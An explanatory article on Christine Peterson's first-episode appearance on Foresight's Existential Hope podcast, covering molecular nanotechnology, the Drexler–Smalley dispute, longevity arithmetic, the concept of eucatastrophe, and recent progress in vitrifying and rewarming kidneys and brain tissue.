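# Christine Peterson's hopeful long-term future on the Existential Hope podcast

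## Christine Peterson and the ideas behind the episode

Christine Peterson is an American forecaster who co-founded the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, life extension and other ambitious technologies. As the guest on the first episode of Foresight's Existential Hope podcast, she forecast large gains in human health and longevity within a century and named the revival of a dog from cryopreservation (storage at very low temperature) as a possible turning point. Her vision of the far future is one of the few hopeful ones that include something researchers could test in a laboratory.

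Peterson has a chemistry degree from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In 1986 she and the engineer Eric Drexler founded Foresight to develop and promote the ideas in his book *Engines of Creation*, published that spring. Foresight Institute's *About* gives 1986 as the founding year, but Foresight Institute's *Christine Peterson*, the show notes for the episode, gives 1987. In 1991 Peterson, Drexler and Gayle Pergamit published *Unbounding the Future*, which uses scenarios to explain nanotechnology to lay readers. Much of her work since then has also been explaining the subject to lay audiences. According to *Christine Peterson on Nanotechnology* (Danaylov, 2013), she tries in her lectures to distinguish near-term commercial products from the much larger changes she expects some decades later. She also has a personal stake in the subject, having signed up in the mid-1980s with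 the Alcor Life Extension Foundation, which stores people at low temperature after legal death in the hope that later medicine can revive them.

Outside nanotechnology Peterson is best known for two words. In late 1997 Foresight was holding weekly meetings on computer security, which it thought essential to safe nanotechnology and AI, and the people there liked software whose code anyone could read and change. The usual name, "free software", made newcomers think of price. As Peterson (2018) recalls in *How I coined the term 'open source'*, she came up with "open source software" and, being no programmer, let an ally slip it into the talk at a strategy meeting on 5 February 1998. Within minutes somebody else was using it. The Open Source Initiative, the movement's standards body, credits her with the suggestion. A company called Caldera had written of an "open source code model" in 1996,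 so her claim is strongest for the term that caught on. (The year is 1998; *Foresight Institute's Christine Peterson*, the notes to another podcast, has 1988 by mistake.)

### Building with molecules

The technology behind Peterson's medical hopes is molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of building materials and machines by placing molecules with atomic precision. It starts from the idea that the arrangement of atoms matters more than the ingredients. Arrangement distinguishes a computer chip from sand, and healthy tissue from a tumour. The physicist Richard Feynman suggested in 1959 that small machines might build things atom by atom. In a 1981 paper, Drexler proposed a way to develop such machines, starting with proteins, which make up most of the molecular machines in living cells. Engineers could redesign proteins to hold reactive chemical groups in exact positions, then use those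 proteins to make better tools. After several generations of improved tools, they would have machines that can build almost any structure the laws of nature allow.

Drexler called such a machine an assembler, and in 1986 he imagined swarms of them, some able to copy themselves. He later dropped the idea of swarms. Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology* gives two reasons: further analysis showed that a desktop factory the size of a microwave oven would be more efficient, and the idea of runaway replicators consuming the world ("grey goo") had kept many scientists from taking the proposal seriously.

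In an October 2015 interview with the podcaster Stephan Spencer, Peterson divided the development of nanotechnology into three stages: nanomaterials, such as the coating on stain-resistant trousers; devices that work at the nanoscale; and whole systems of molecular machines. She thought the field was then moving from materials to devices. Over the next ten years, she expected mainly better detection, imaging and treatment of cancer, with drugs that hit tumour cells and spare more of the healthy ones. This was already mainstream research, and it doesn't require molecular machines.

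The large medical promises depend on the systems. In Get Yourself Optimized's *A Glimpse at the Future Lifespan of Humans with Christine Peterson*, Peterson describes doctors sending molecular machines into the body to read the DNA of many cells. A computer would work out from those readings what the sequence ought to be. Mutations picked up during life mostly differ from cell to cell, so the version that most cells share is usually the original. The machines would then restore that version, one cell at a time. With inherited defects, the version most cells share is the faulty one, so the computer would need some outside standard of health. Peterson wanted to treat those defects too, by repairing them after birth, which would avoid altering the DNA that parents pass on.

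After DNA, Peterson gave other examples of molecules out of place: proteins that have become chemically tied together, the plaques of Alzheimer's disease, and cataracts. She reasoned that with enough time, computing power and the right tools, medicine could put these molecules back, and that ageing could be treated the same way. The one exception she allowed was damage that destroys the information needed for the repair, as when a truck runs over your head.

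That exception is wider than she made it sound. In advanced Alzheimer's disease, plaques are only part of the damage. Nerve cells have also died, along with any memories their connections held. Comparison with neighbouring cells can't recover those memories, because every brain is wired differently. Molecular repair might therefore halt the disease without restoring what the patient has forgotten. Peterson described these capabilities as very long-term and "extraordinarily theoretical", and she argues only that physics permits them, without offering a date or a design.

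### The quarrel over assemblers

A well-known dispute concerned whether physics permits them. Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering fullerenes (cage-shaped carbon molecules), had become interested in nanotechnology through Drexler's book. He turned against its central idea in September 2001, in a *Scientific American* article titled *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*. According to the summary under the headline, the tiny robots would never arrive.

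Smalley's first objection was the "fat fingers" problem. He argued that in an ordinary chemical reaction, some five to fifteen atoms move together in a space no more than a nanometre across. A machine that fully controlled the reaction would need a manipulator for each atom, and the manipulators would not fit because they are made of atoms themselves. His second objection, the "sticky fingers" problem, was that an atom would bond to the manipulator carrying it, so the manipulator would often be unable to release it at the right spot.

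Drexler answered in an open letter in 2003. *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003) printed it with three further letters in the trade magazine *Chemical & Engineering News*. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed fingers for single atoms. His machines would bring whole reactive molecules together, and the atoms in each molecule would stay in place because they are bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes and ribosomes (the cell's protein-building machines) also work without fingers. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, add that many reactions have only two partners, so a surface can hold one while a single tip brings up the other. Experimenters had already done this with a scanning tunnelling microscope. Freitas and Merkle design such systems themselves and are hardly neutral, but they seem right on this point.

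Smalley then made a new and better argument. If the assembler worked like an enzyme, he said, it would need water and couldn't make anything that is unstable in water. That would rule out silicon crystals, steel, and most of the materials modern industry depends on. If it worked without water, Smalley wanted to know what chemistry it would use. Drexler replied that it would use mechanosynthesis, chemistry guided by mechanical positioning instead of solvents and random motion. Conveyors and positioners would bring the reactants together at the chosen site and keep them away from everything else, so most side reactions would never start. By his calculations, suitably chosen reactions could run at least a million times a second, as reliably as the switches in a computer.

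Smalley did not change his mind. He wrote that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one. He expected the reactions that would work reliably this way to make up "a very, very short list".

The exchange settled little. The two men agreed that fingers for single atoms would fail and that enzyme-like tools can do precise chemistry. They never agreed on how many useful reactions a dry machine could drive, and neither had an experiment that would decide it. The New Atlantis (2004), in an essay friendly to Drexler, held that nobody had sustained a scientific case against him. That may be true, but a design can survive criticism and still be far from a working machine. The fairest verdict came from a committee of the US National Research Council, which examined the feasibility of such manufacturing in *A Matter of Size* (2006). In the passage quoted in Foresight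 Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, the committee found that the reliability of these systems was very hard to predict and that the experiments that might support a prediction were missing, and it asked for those experiments.

Extrapolating from the history of self-copying machines, Freitas and Merkle suggested an optimistic date of 2015 to 2019 for the first assembler or nanofactory, but those years passed without one. Foresight has offered $250,000 since 1996 for a working nanoscale robotic arm and computing device, and the prize was still unclaimed twenty years later.

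Smalley's argument only partly applies to what Peterson described, though. He thought it was impossible to build a machine that could make nearly anything, including a copy of itself. But he granted that enzyme-like tools in water can work on what he called the "meat and bone of biology", which is what doctors want to repair. Cells already mend their own DNA with enzymes. A medicine built from improved versions of such molecules could do some of what Peterson described even if Smalley was right about diamond and steel. It would still have to reach the right cells and act correctly there, and the two men's letters don't explain how it could.

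### Ten thousand years

Peterson told Spencer that people would live about 10,000 years if the repairs worked and only accidents could kill them. She gave no source for the figure, but the calculation is easy to reconstruct.

Let *p* be the chance that a person dies in an accident in any one year, and let it stay the same for ever. The chance of surviving *t* years is then (1 − *p*)^*t*. Adding up those chances for every year from now on gives the expected remaining life:

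1 + (1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² + … = 1/*p*

An expected lifespan of 10,000 years therefore requires a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted about 223,000 deaths from unintentional injury in 2023, or about 67 per 100,000 people. At that rate, the expected lifespan, 1/*p*, is about 1,500 years. The risk would have to be nearly seven times lower to reach Peterson's figure, and the CDC count leaves out murder and suicide.

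Her figure has some support. Close to half of those deaths were poisonings, mostly drug overdoses, and many of the rest were falls among old people whose bodies could not recover. Medicine that can rebuild cells ought to save a good share of both groups. *Foresight co-founder on the future of the human lifespan*, Foresight Institute's summary of the interview, restricts fatal accidents to those that destroy the brain, which are far fewer. One could defend 10,000 years, or a larger number, on that basis. The figure is best read as an order of magnitude that depends almost entirely on what counts as a fatal accident.

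It is also an average that most people would not reach. With a constant risk of death of 1 in 10,000 a year, half would die within about 6,900 years, and only 37 per cent would live to 10,000.

The 10,000-year estimate depends most on the assumption that people die one at a time. If a war or plague had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing everybody, the expected lifespan would drop to about 900 years, and safer roads would do little to raise it. Peterson suggested that a record of the brain's molecular structure could serve as a backup copy and remove even the 10,000-year limit. But somebody would still have to keep the backup and restore the person from it, so anyone who hopes to live for millennia has to care whether civilisation lasts that long.

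### Existential hope

Allison Duettmann, who co-hosts the podcast, has made the same connection in the opposite direction. In *Allison Duettmann on Existential Hope at EARD2021*, a 2021 interview with Elena Milova, she argued that people who expected to be alive in the far future would have "skin in the game" and would work harder to prevent disasters. Her guess about motives is plausible, though people also discount their own futures, as Duettmann admitted she does.

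The phrase "existential hope" predates the podcast and comes from *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), in which the Oxford philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord tried to improve the definition of an existential catastrophe. They thought extinction was too narrow a test, since a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would also ruin the future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had covered that case by including the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. But if there is a slight chance of escape, the loss may not be permanent, and it is unclear whether a catastrophe has happened. Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value, which is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability.

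"Existential Risk and Existential Hope: Definitions" describes the opposite of an existential catastrophe as an existential eucatastrophe, an event after which there is much more expected value than before. Existential hope is the chance of such an event. The word "eucatastrophe" comes from J. R. R. Tolkien, who coined it for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale.

Their example of a tyranny shows how this works. Suppose a free future is worth 100, a future under the regime is worth 10, and the chance of escape is 5 per cent. The expected value is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 10 = 14.5. If people do escape, it jumps to 100, so the escape is a eucatastrophe. If the chance of escape had been 95 per cent all along, the expected value would already have been 95.5, and the same escape would have added only 4.5. Their real examples are the origin of life and, to the extent that it was not inevitable,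 the rise of intelligence.

Peterson said she "would be surprised" if health and longevity did not improve greatly within a century. If she is right about the odds, the expected value of the future already includes most of that gain, so its arrival would not be a eucatastrophe, which has to be unlikely beforehand. A eucatastrophe also has to change the real odds, not just make people more cheerful, since Cotton-Barratt and Ord have objective probabilities in mind.

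In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves asks how useful the concept of eucatastrophe would be in practice. Cotton-Barratt and Ord concede that missing a eucatastrophe already counts as a catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. They defend the concept on the grounds that people find it easier to think about events than about things that fail to happen.

Duettmann, who had joined Foresight in 2015, took the idea beyond philosophy. By August 2018 she had started existentialhope.com, named after the paper. Moore (2018), introducing the site for the rationality project ClearerThinking, described 24 pages of readings and suggested actions on subjects from AI to life extension, including one page on the risks to civilisation. All were open to public comment. Duettmann wanted to replace fatalism with "intelligent optimism" and to give people things to do as well as ideas. Her own route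 to the project began with a longing not to die, which she told Milova was one of her first memories. She said that the existentialist philosophers had consoled her only in part, and that she found what she wanted among transhumanists, who hope to extend the limits of human life with technology. She later became Foresight's president and held the post until October 2026. The podcast grew out of the same project as a way to collect hopeful scenarios that might come about, and Peterson's was the first.

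## What Peterson said in the podcast's first episode

Peterson's episode probably came out in February or March 2022, since Foresight Institute had promised one episode a month and its episode list dates the second to 31 March. The podcast soon fell behind that schedule, with the third episode appearing on 17 June and the fourth on 26 August. Allison Duettmann hosts it with Beatrice Erkers, Foresight's chief of operations, who came from publishing and runs the Existential Hope programme. Everything attributed to the episode below comes from the show notes in Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope Podcast* and from Foresight's newsletter launching the series.

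Foresight called each instalment a "Hope Drop". In each, a guest described a hopeful future, an artist made a picture of it, and Foresight offered a small prize for a story on the same theme. Peterson's conversation covered cryopreserved pets, science-fiction recommendations and the future of longevity, and two forecasts from it are on record.

### A date without a measure, and a measure without a date

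Peterson said the science of human health looked "super encouraging". She "would be surprised if we can't make substantial, major improvements" to health and longevity in the next hundred years.

This forecast has a deadline of about 2122 and expresses a good deal of confidence, since people are seldom surprised to lose an even bet. But it includes no measure of success. Ten more years of healthy life would seem a major improvement to most people, but would presumably disappoint someone who had spoken in 2015 of living for 10,000 years.

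Peterson's forecast of major gains in life expectancy by 2122 is bolder than the historical trend makes it look. Global life expectancy has risen by 40 years since 1925, according to the notes to a 2026 episode of Foresight Institute's *The Existential Hope Podcast* with Marc Canal of the McKinsey Global Institute. But much of that rise came from saving infants and children, who then lived lives of ordinary length. Once nearly all children survive, large gains have to come from preventing or treating the diseases of old age, where medicine has made slower progress. Ordinary medicine could still fulfil the forecast without any molecular machines.

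Peterson imagined a dog that had died and was later revived. "I don't think it's as unlikely as many may think," she said, adding that it could happen but she didn't know exactly when.

That is a weak claim. If many people put the chance at one in a million, then anyone who puts it at one in a thousand agrees with her. The missing deadline weakens it further. Suppose that researchers have the same chance *h* of success in every year. The chance that they succeed within *t* years is then

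1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*

If *h*, the yearly chance of success, is 0.1 per cent, the chance of reviving a dog within a century is about 10 per cent. If *h* is 1 per cent, the chance is 63 per cent, and at 5 per cent success is almost certain. Peterson's statement that "this could happen" is consistent with all three. She sets no deadline, and over unlimited time even the smallest constant chance adds up to near certainty, so her statement commits her to little more than the view that nothing in physics or biology forbids it. Without a deadline, her claim also can't be proved wrong by waiting.

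Peterson set her longevity forecast for 2122 but gave no measure of success, so people may well argue then about whether health has improved enough to count. They would have much less to argue about if a dog walked again after years in cold storage, but she gave no date for that.

### Why a dog

It would be easier for people to see a dog revived than to see a treatment extend human life. To show directly that a treatment adds ten years to human life, researchers have to wait for the people who took it to die and then compare average lifespans. A dog's revival would happen on a single day, and anyone could watch it on film.

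The dog's revival would also be fairly easy to check. A laboratory could match its DNA to a sample taken before cooling, and inspectors could monitor the storage tank. Trainers could teach the dog commands before it was cooled. If it still obeyed them after revival, that would be evidence that its memories had survived. A revived kidney could not provide such evidence, and a revived worm could provide only a little. Most people also know how a healthy dog behaves and would notice if something was wrong.

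Other guests on the podcast chose futures that nobody could check in this way. Chiara Marletto, an Oxford physicist, hoped for a world in which everybody can think creatively without worrying about food or rent, and in which children grow up loving knowledge. Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope Special*, the announcement of her episode, calls this "very utopian". Her future would arrive gradually and people would disagree about whether it had arrived, though it is attractive and arguably more important than Peterson's.

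Peterson's event still needs a tighter definition, because the newsletter describes it in two ways. In Foresight's paraphrase, a dog returns to active life after cryopreservation. A team could meet that standard by cooling a healthy dog under anaesthetic and warming it up again. In Peterson's own words, the dog has died, so the team would also have to repair whatever killed it and any damage done between its heart stopping and the cooling taking effect.

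The difference matters to anyone with a cryonics contract. Reviving the healthy dog would show that cryopreservation of a large animal is reversible, but reviving the dead one would come much closer to showing that cryonics can work. Even that result would apply only to bodies preserved in the same way. Cryonics organisations have stored people after long illnesses, sometimes after delays, and with older methods than a future laboratory would use, so sceptics and enthusiasts could still disagree about what the result meant for those patients.

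### Would it be a eucatastrophe?

The launch newsletter first explains "eucatastrophe" as a "good surprise", then gives Cotton-Barratt and Ord's stricter definition, a large rise in expected value. The revived dog would be a good surprise to almost everyone. It is harder to say whether it would meet the stricter definition, because a demonstration can change people's beliefs about the future without changing the future itself.

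Made-up numbers can illustrate the problem. Suppose a future in which doctors can revive cryopreserved people is worth 100, and one in which they can't is worth 80. Before anybody revives a dog, a careful observer gives the better future a 20 per cent chance, so the expected value of the future is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 80 = 84. Once someone revives a dog, the observer raises the chance to 90 per cent, and the expected value rises to 98.

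The observer's estimate has risen by 14 points, but the future itself may not have improved. Suppose the method was always sound and researchers were always likely to find it, so that the true chance was 90 per cent from the start. Then the future was already worth 98 while the dog was in the tank, and only the observer's knowledge has changed. To count as a eucatastrophe, the revival has to change the true chance. If the excitement attracts enough money and talent to raise that chance from 90 to 95 per cent, the expected value rises from 98 to 99. The observer's estimate has then risen by 15 points in total, 14 from learning the true chance and one from an actual improvement in it.

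Looser definitions make this distinction easy to miss. Sandberg's *A bit of existential hope for Christmas (and beyond)*, a blog post by a colleague of Cotton-Barratt and Ord, describes existential hope as the chance that "things could turn out much better than expected". By that standard, a pessimist could have a eucatastrophe just by reading good news in a journal.

Two people who work with pets think demonstrations like the one with the dog have real effects. Matt Kaeberlein, a biologist who studies whether the drug rapamycin can slow ageing in dogs, told the physician Peter Attia on his podcast that rigorous proof of longer, healthier lives in pet dogs would be "a huge step" towards the support and credibility his field needs. Kai Micah Mills, who founded the pet-preservation company Cryopets, believes pets are the first step towards making cryonics mainstream, according to Live Forever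 Club's *We're bringing hundreds of pets on the wait list every week*. Both men have an interest in the answer, and Kaeberlein was talking about a drug for living animals. But his reasoning should apply even more strongly to cryopreservation, which has less credibility and so more to gain.

There are two reasons to expect a smaller effect. First, a breakthrough can also reduce acceptance. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, researchers took up cloning, but many governments banned its use for human reproduction. Second, a team would probably have to succeed with organs and smaller animals before it could revive a dog, and those successes would already have brought in much of the money and talent. By the time a dog was revived, the change might be well under way.

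The best case for the dog is that it could help people who are alive now. Peterson's hundred-year forecast is of little use to someone who is already 50, but reliable preservation would let that person wait for the treatments, however late they came. About 60 million people die every year, so a demonstration that brought reliable human cryopreservation forward by even a few years could in principle save a great many lives.

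It would still probably fall short of an *existential* eucatastrophe. The definition compares the gain with everything the future might contain, including all the people not yet born, and saving even a hundred million lives could be a small addition to that. The dog would need to have some further effect, such as leading people to take much better care of civilisation because they expected to be around for it, which is possible but a long way from a result in one laboratory animal.

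Peterson may have meant something more modest. Foresight reports that she suggested the revival as an event that would inspire existential hope, and as a possible turning point "in terms of longevity". The second claim is easy to accept, because reviving a dog would show that a large mammal can come back from cryopreservation. Most people now dismiss the idea because they doubt this is possible.

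### The artwork, the prizes and the 2023 workshop

Foresight asked a visual artist called TTY to imagine the dog's return, and offered the picture for sale as an NFT (non-fungible token), a blockchain entry that records who owns a digital item. TTY is mainly interested in what the newsletter calls "physical dematerialization", so he was an unusual choice for a story about an animal getting its body back. When Foresight later released the artwork for Marletto's episode, it promised the proceeds to scientific research.

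The writing prize was 0.15 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, then worth about $500. Entrants had to describe a day in the life when a dog has come back from cryopreservation. Foresight wanted to know how people would feel, how they would react and what hope they might draw from it, because it thought stories make abstract things seem real. The prompt suits that aim, but it leaves out the harder questions of how the dog was revived and what would happen next. The answers to those questions determine whether the event improves the future or only makes people feel better.

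A second prize of the same size was for a better word than "eucatastrophe". Foresight had found that many listeners heard only an odd pronunciation of "catastrophe", and it was open to suggestions from any language, including Greek and Latin. In the forum discussion *Increasing existential hope as an effective cause*, a commenter who appears to be one of the two philosophers recalls that early drafts of their paper used only "existential eucatastrophe", until somebody pointed out that the word was obscure and that most readers would notice the "catastrophe" in it. "Existential hope" was an imperfect solution. English has "risk" for the chance of something bad, but no ordinary word for the chance of something good. Another commenter would have preferred new terms, "astronomical risks" and "astronomical benefits". The competition didn't replace the old word immediately, since Foresight still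 wrote of a guest's "eucatastrophe scenario" when it announced Marletto's episode.

Peterson returned to the theme on 27 February 2023 with a talk called "Historic Perspectives on Long-term Futurism" at Foresight's Existential Hope Day in San Francisco. The event's announcement, *Existential Hope Day satellite to EAG Bay Area February 27*, said that people pay much attention to threats to human existence and little to what they should aim for instead. *Existential Hope Day 2023* (Duettmann and Erkers, 2023) lists Peterson's talk but summarises only a conversation in which she joined Ord, the economist Robin Hanson, Anna Yelizarova of the Future of Life Institute and Will Zeng of the Unitary Fund. The speakers discussed a solemn path for humanity and a more hopeful one, and urged the audience to help bring about the second. The summary is too general to show what Peterson contributed.

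The day also produced six written scenarios of good futures, which give some idea of how widely people who shared Peterson's general outlook had taken up her theme. They include a society spread across space habitats with fish ponds, and a countryside crossed by pathways for flying electric bicycles. One includes milestones of fewer wars and higher approval ratings for Congress within ten years. AI features in four of the six. Only one mentions longevity by name, as something that advanced AI and clean energy have made abundant, and none mentions cryopreservation.

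## Progress since the episode towards longer lives and revival from freezing

When Peterson imagined the revived dog, nobody had reliably transplanted an organ after vitrification, or cooling into an ice-free glass. According to Scientific American, the only animal to have received a vitrified organ was given a rabbit kidney that had been vitrified for about ten minutes and worked poorly afterwards. Since then, a group at the University of Minnesota has transplanted vitrified kidneys that worked, first in rats and then in pigs, and a group in Germany has recovered electrical activity from mouse brains.

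### How to stop an organ and start it again

Ice causes much of the damage when tissue freezes. To keep ice from forming, researchers replace much of the tissue's water with cryoprotectants, chemicals similar to antifreeze, and cool the tissue so fast that the liquid stiffens into a glass before crystals can grow. Molecules in the glass barely move, so decay practically stops.

Han, Rao and colleagues (2023), in *Vitrification and nanowarming enable long-term organ cryopreservation and life-sustaining kidney transplantation*, did this with rat kidneys. They flushed each kidney with cold preservation fluid, then pumped in cryoprotectant at a gradually rising concentration, because a sudden strong dose would have pulled water out of the cells too quickly. The chemicals need time to pass from the blood vessels into the cells but do more harm the longer they stay, so the timing was a compromise.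 In the last few minutes the team added coated iron oxide particles, which remained in the blood vessels.

Every cryoprotectant has a critical cooling rate, and ice forms if the tissue cools more slowly than that. For this mixture in kidney tissue the rate was 2 °C a minute, and the team cooled the kidneys at about 20 °C a minute. They paused just above −128 °C, where the mixture turns to glass, to let the whole kidney reach the same temperature, because glass is brittle and cracks if one part shrinks before another. They then stored the kidneys at −150 °C for between 1 and 100 days.

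Warming is harder than cooling because ice can also form on the way up, and preventing it typically requires a rate about ten times faster. A warm bath heats the surface first, so the middle may freeze and the temperature difference may crack the organ. Han and colleagues put the kidney inside a coil that produces a rapidly alternating magnetic field, which made the iron oxide particles give off heat throughout the organ. This "nanowarming" reached 72 °C a minute, above the roughly 50 °C a minute needed to prevent ice in the mixture. Washing out the chemicals, again in gradual steps, took another two hours.

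Five rats then received these kidneys after surgeons had removed both of their own. All five survived the 30-day study, as did five rats with fresh transplants. The rewarmed kidneys took 40 to 45 minutes to make urine, compared with a few minutes for the fresh ones, and worked badly at first. Blood levels of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, peaked on the second or third day and returned to normal in about three weeks.

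The team also loaded some kidneys with cryoprotectant and washed it out without cooling them to a glass. Those kidneys did about as well as the vitrified ones on a perfusion machine, which pumps fluid through an organ to test it. An older cryoprotectant did far more damage even without vitrification. So the chemicals probably caused most of the remaining injury, and the cold caused little of it.

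### From a rat's kidney to a pig's

Larger organs cool more slowly because heat has to escape through the surface. The time this takes grows roughly with the square of the distance the heat must travel. Gangwar, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Physical vitrification and nanowarming at liter-scale CPA volumes*, studied the effect in bags of cryoprotectant holding between half a litre and three litres. They described the size of each bag by its volume divided by its surface area, which rose from 1.2 to 2.2 centimetres. The square rule predicts that cooling at the centre should slow by a factor of

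(2.2 / 1.2)² ≈ 3.4

Their computer model gave rates of 1.36 °C a minute for the small bag and 0.45 for the large one, a factor of 3.0.

Slow cooling requires stronger chemicals. A mixture called VS55, which must cool at about 2.5 °C a minute, formed ice in every bag. M22, which needs only about 0.1 °C a minute, turned to glass even at three litres. But M22 is more concentrated, at roughly 9.4 moles per litre, and concentrations of 8 to 9 are already significantly toxic, according to *Toxicity Measurements for Human-Scale Organ Vitrification CPAs*.

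Nanowarming largely avoids the size problem because the heat starts inside the organ. Gangwar and colleagues warmed two litres of M22 at 88 °C a minute, about 200 times the rate required for M22. They still had to cool slowly to avoid cracking, and the three-litre bag took more than 12 hours. They also vitrified pig livers but couldn't warm them because the livers were too wide for the coil. None of this work tested whether living tissue would survive.

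In October 2026 the Minnesota group reported that it had rewarmed working pig kidneys, which weigh about 100 grams and are close to human kidneys in size. Shcheglova (2026) reports in *Почку свиньи превратили в стекло и год хранили при -150 °C* that eight kidneys went onto perfusion machines, and that surgeons transplanted three more into pigs and watched them for two hours. All three regained blood flow and made urine. The kidney that made headlines, stored for 366 days, was one of the eight on the machines and was not transplanted.

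The rewarmed kidneys made about two-thirds of the normal amount of urine and showed injuries that the researchers blame on the cryoprotectant, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report. Greg Fahy, a pioneer of vitrification, said the experiments could not show whether the kidneys would have kept an animal alive. He is right, since two hours is too short to tell, and the rat kidneys were at their worst on the second and third days. The group plans longer tests in pigs and experiments with human kidneys. According to the preprint, quoted in Phelan's *Scientists Just Revived Pig Kidneys Frozen for a Year* (2026), the remaining difficulties at human scale include cooling, getting the chemicals into the tissue and the chemicals' toxicity, as well as warming.

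Partial freezing, a gentler method, has produced a longer-lasting transplant. The ERC Association's *First Successful Transatlantic Organ Transplantation* reports that in April 2026 researchers in Boston partially froze a pig kidney, stored it at −15 °C and flew it to France, where the transplant survived for a week. The method could be very useful for transplants, but it is less useful for preserving a dog for decades, because chemical reactions slow down at −15 °C but don't stop.

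Until Labs, formerly Cradle, is the company most openly working towards whole-body cryopreservation. Laura Deming and Hunter Davis founded it in San Francisco. It had raised more than $100 million by September 2025, according to Longevity.Technology's *Cryopreservation startup lands $58m to 'pause biological time'*, and plans to start with donor organs. TBPN Digest's *Laura Deming announces $58M raise for cryopreservation startup Intel Labs* (2025), which gets the company's name wrong, reports that Until tests its methods every week on organs of human size. That is a fast pace for biology, but it doesn't show how well the methods work.

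### Brains

Brain experiments matter more than kidney experiments to anyone hoping to get a particular dog back, because kidneys hold no memories. In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, German, Akdas and colleagues (2026) vitrified slices of adult mouse brain and whole mouse brains. After warming them, they examined the hippocampus, a region essential for forming many kinds of memory. Its cells could still fire and pass signals to one another. The connections between cells also showed long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening after heavy use that neuroscientists widely regard as a basis of learning.

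The team tested the whole brains by cutting slices from them after warming, and the recovery was inconsistent and short-lived, according to Particle.news' *PNAS Study Shows Mouse Brain Tissue Regains Short-Term Function After Vitrification*. No mouse was revived. The result also concerns the ability to form new memories, and testing whether old ones survive would require reviving a trained animal.

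Size is also a problem for warming. The protocol warmed tissue at about 4,800 °C a minute. Gangwar and colleagues expect nanowarming to heat a human kidney at about 40 °C a minute. They reached 1,500 °C a minute with a much higher concentration of particles, but only in a one-millilitre vial. A dog's brain would probably need a different mixture that allows slower warming, and the brain would have to tolerate that mixture.

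Very small pieces of human brain tissue can also survive vitrification. *Cryopreservation of human cortical organoids using vitrification* reports that organoids, tiny clusters of brain-like tissue grown in the laboratory, had similar electrical activity after warming to organoids that were never vitrified. The method is mainly useful for storing and shipping laboratory samples.

### What a whole dog would add

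The pig kidney is the largest structure that researchers have vitrified and brought back to partial function. A beagle weighs about a hundred times as much. If its chest is 20 centimetres across and roughly cylindrical, its volume divided by its surface area is about 5 centimetres. Extending the square rule from the three-litre bag gives a cooling rate at the centre of

0.45 × (2.2 / 5)² ≈ 0.09 °C a minute

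That is slightly below the 0.1 °C a minute that M22 needs, and tissue usually takes up less than the full concentration, which raises the required rate. A chihuahua with a chest about 11 centimetres across would cool at roughly 0.3 °C a minute. These crude estimates suggest that the first revived dog would be small.

Getting the chemicals to every part of a dog would be harder. They travel through the blood vessels, and in both the rat kidneys and the pig livers, ice formed in nearby fat, where the supply was poor. A surgeon can trim fat from a kidney, but a dog also has cartilage and eye lenses, which have no blood vessels at all. Researchers have also used different mixtures for different organs, whereas one mixture would probably have to suit a whole body.

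All the organs would then have to recover together. The rats with rewarmed kidneys had too much acid and potassium in their blood for about two weeks, but they had healthy hearts, lungs and brains to help them survive. A dog rewarmed whole would have no healthy organs to rely on. Life-support machines could do the work of some organs for a time, but not the brain's.

All this assumes a healthy dog, cooled under anaesthetic, but Peterson described one that had already died. When the heart stops, blood can clot and small vessels can close, which prevents both the cryoprotectant and the warming particles from reaching the tissue beyond them. The Minnesota researchers gave their pigs an anti-clotting drug before killing them, then flushed the livers at once. Even careful cold storage has limits. The one rat kidney that Han and colleagues kept at refrigerator temperature for 60 hours failed during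 the transplant operation.

The experiments since 2022 support Peterson's view that revival is less unlikely than many people think, but mainly for an animal that was healthy when the cooling began. For such an animal, most of the known obstacles are extensions of problems researchers have already solved in a kidney. None of these experiments attempted the extra repairs needed for a dog that had already died.

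### The hundred-year forecast

Peterson also expected major improvements in health and longevity by about 2122. There is some encouragement in the past century, when life expectancy in rich countries rose by about 30 years. *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (Olshansky et al., 2024) used death records from 1990 to 2019 to examine whether that pace was continuing in the United States, Hong Kong and the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, including Japan, Spain and Switzerland.

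sportärztezeitung's *Lebensverlängerung im 21. Jahrhundert* reports that gains in life expectancy had slowed. It says that more than 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men are unlikely to reach 100, and that radical life extension is implausible this century unless medicine can slow ageing considerably. "Radical" here means a gain of about three years per decade, the average pace of the twentieth century. Peterson's 10,000 years is far outside the range the paper considers.

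A simple calculation shows why they make an exception for slower ageing. An adult's yearly risk of death doubles about every eight years. Let *h* be the risk at age 50 and *D* the number of years it takes to double. Half of the people alive at 50 will have died after *T* years, where

(*h*/*k*)(e^(*kT*) − 1) = ln 2, with *k* = ln 2 / *D*

With *h* at 0.4 per cent and *D* at 8 years, *T* is 32, so half have died by 82. If medicine halved the risk of death at every age from 50 onwards, an enormous achievement, half would have died by about 90. The gain is less than eight years because the risk would still double every eight years. If a treatment instead made the risk double every 16 years, half would still be alive at 99. Treating diseases one by one mostly lowers *h*. Most of the replies to the study depend on slowing ageing, which lengthens *D*.

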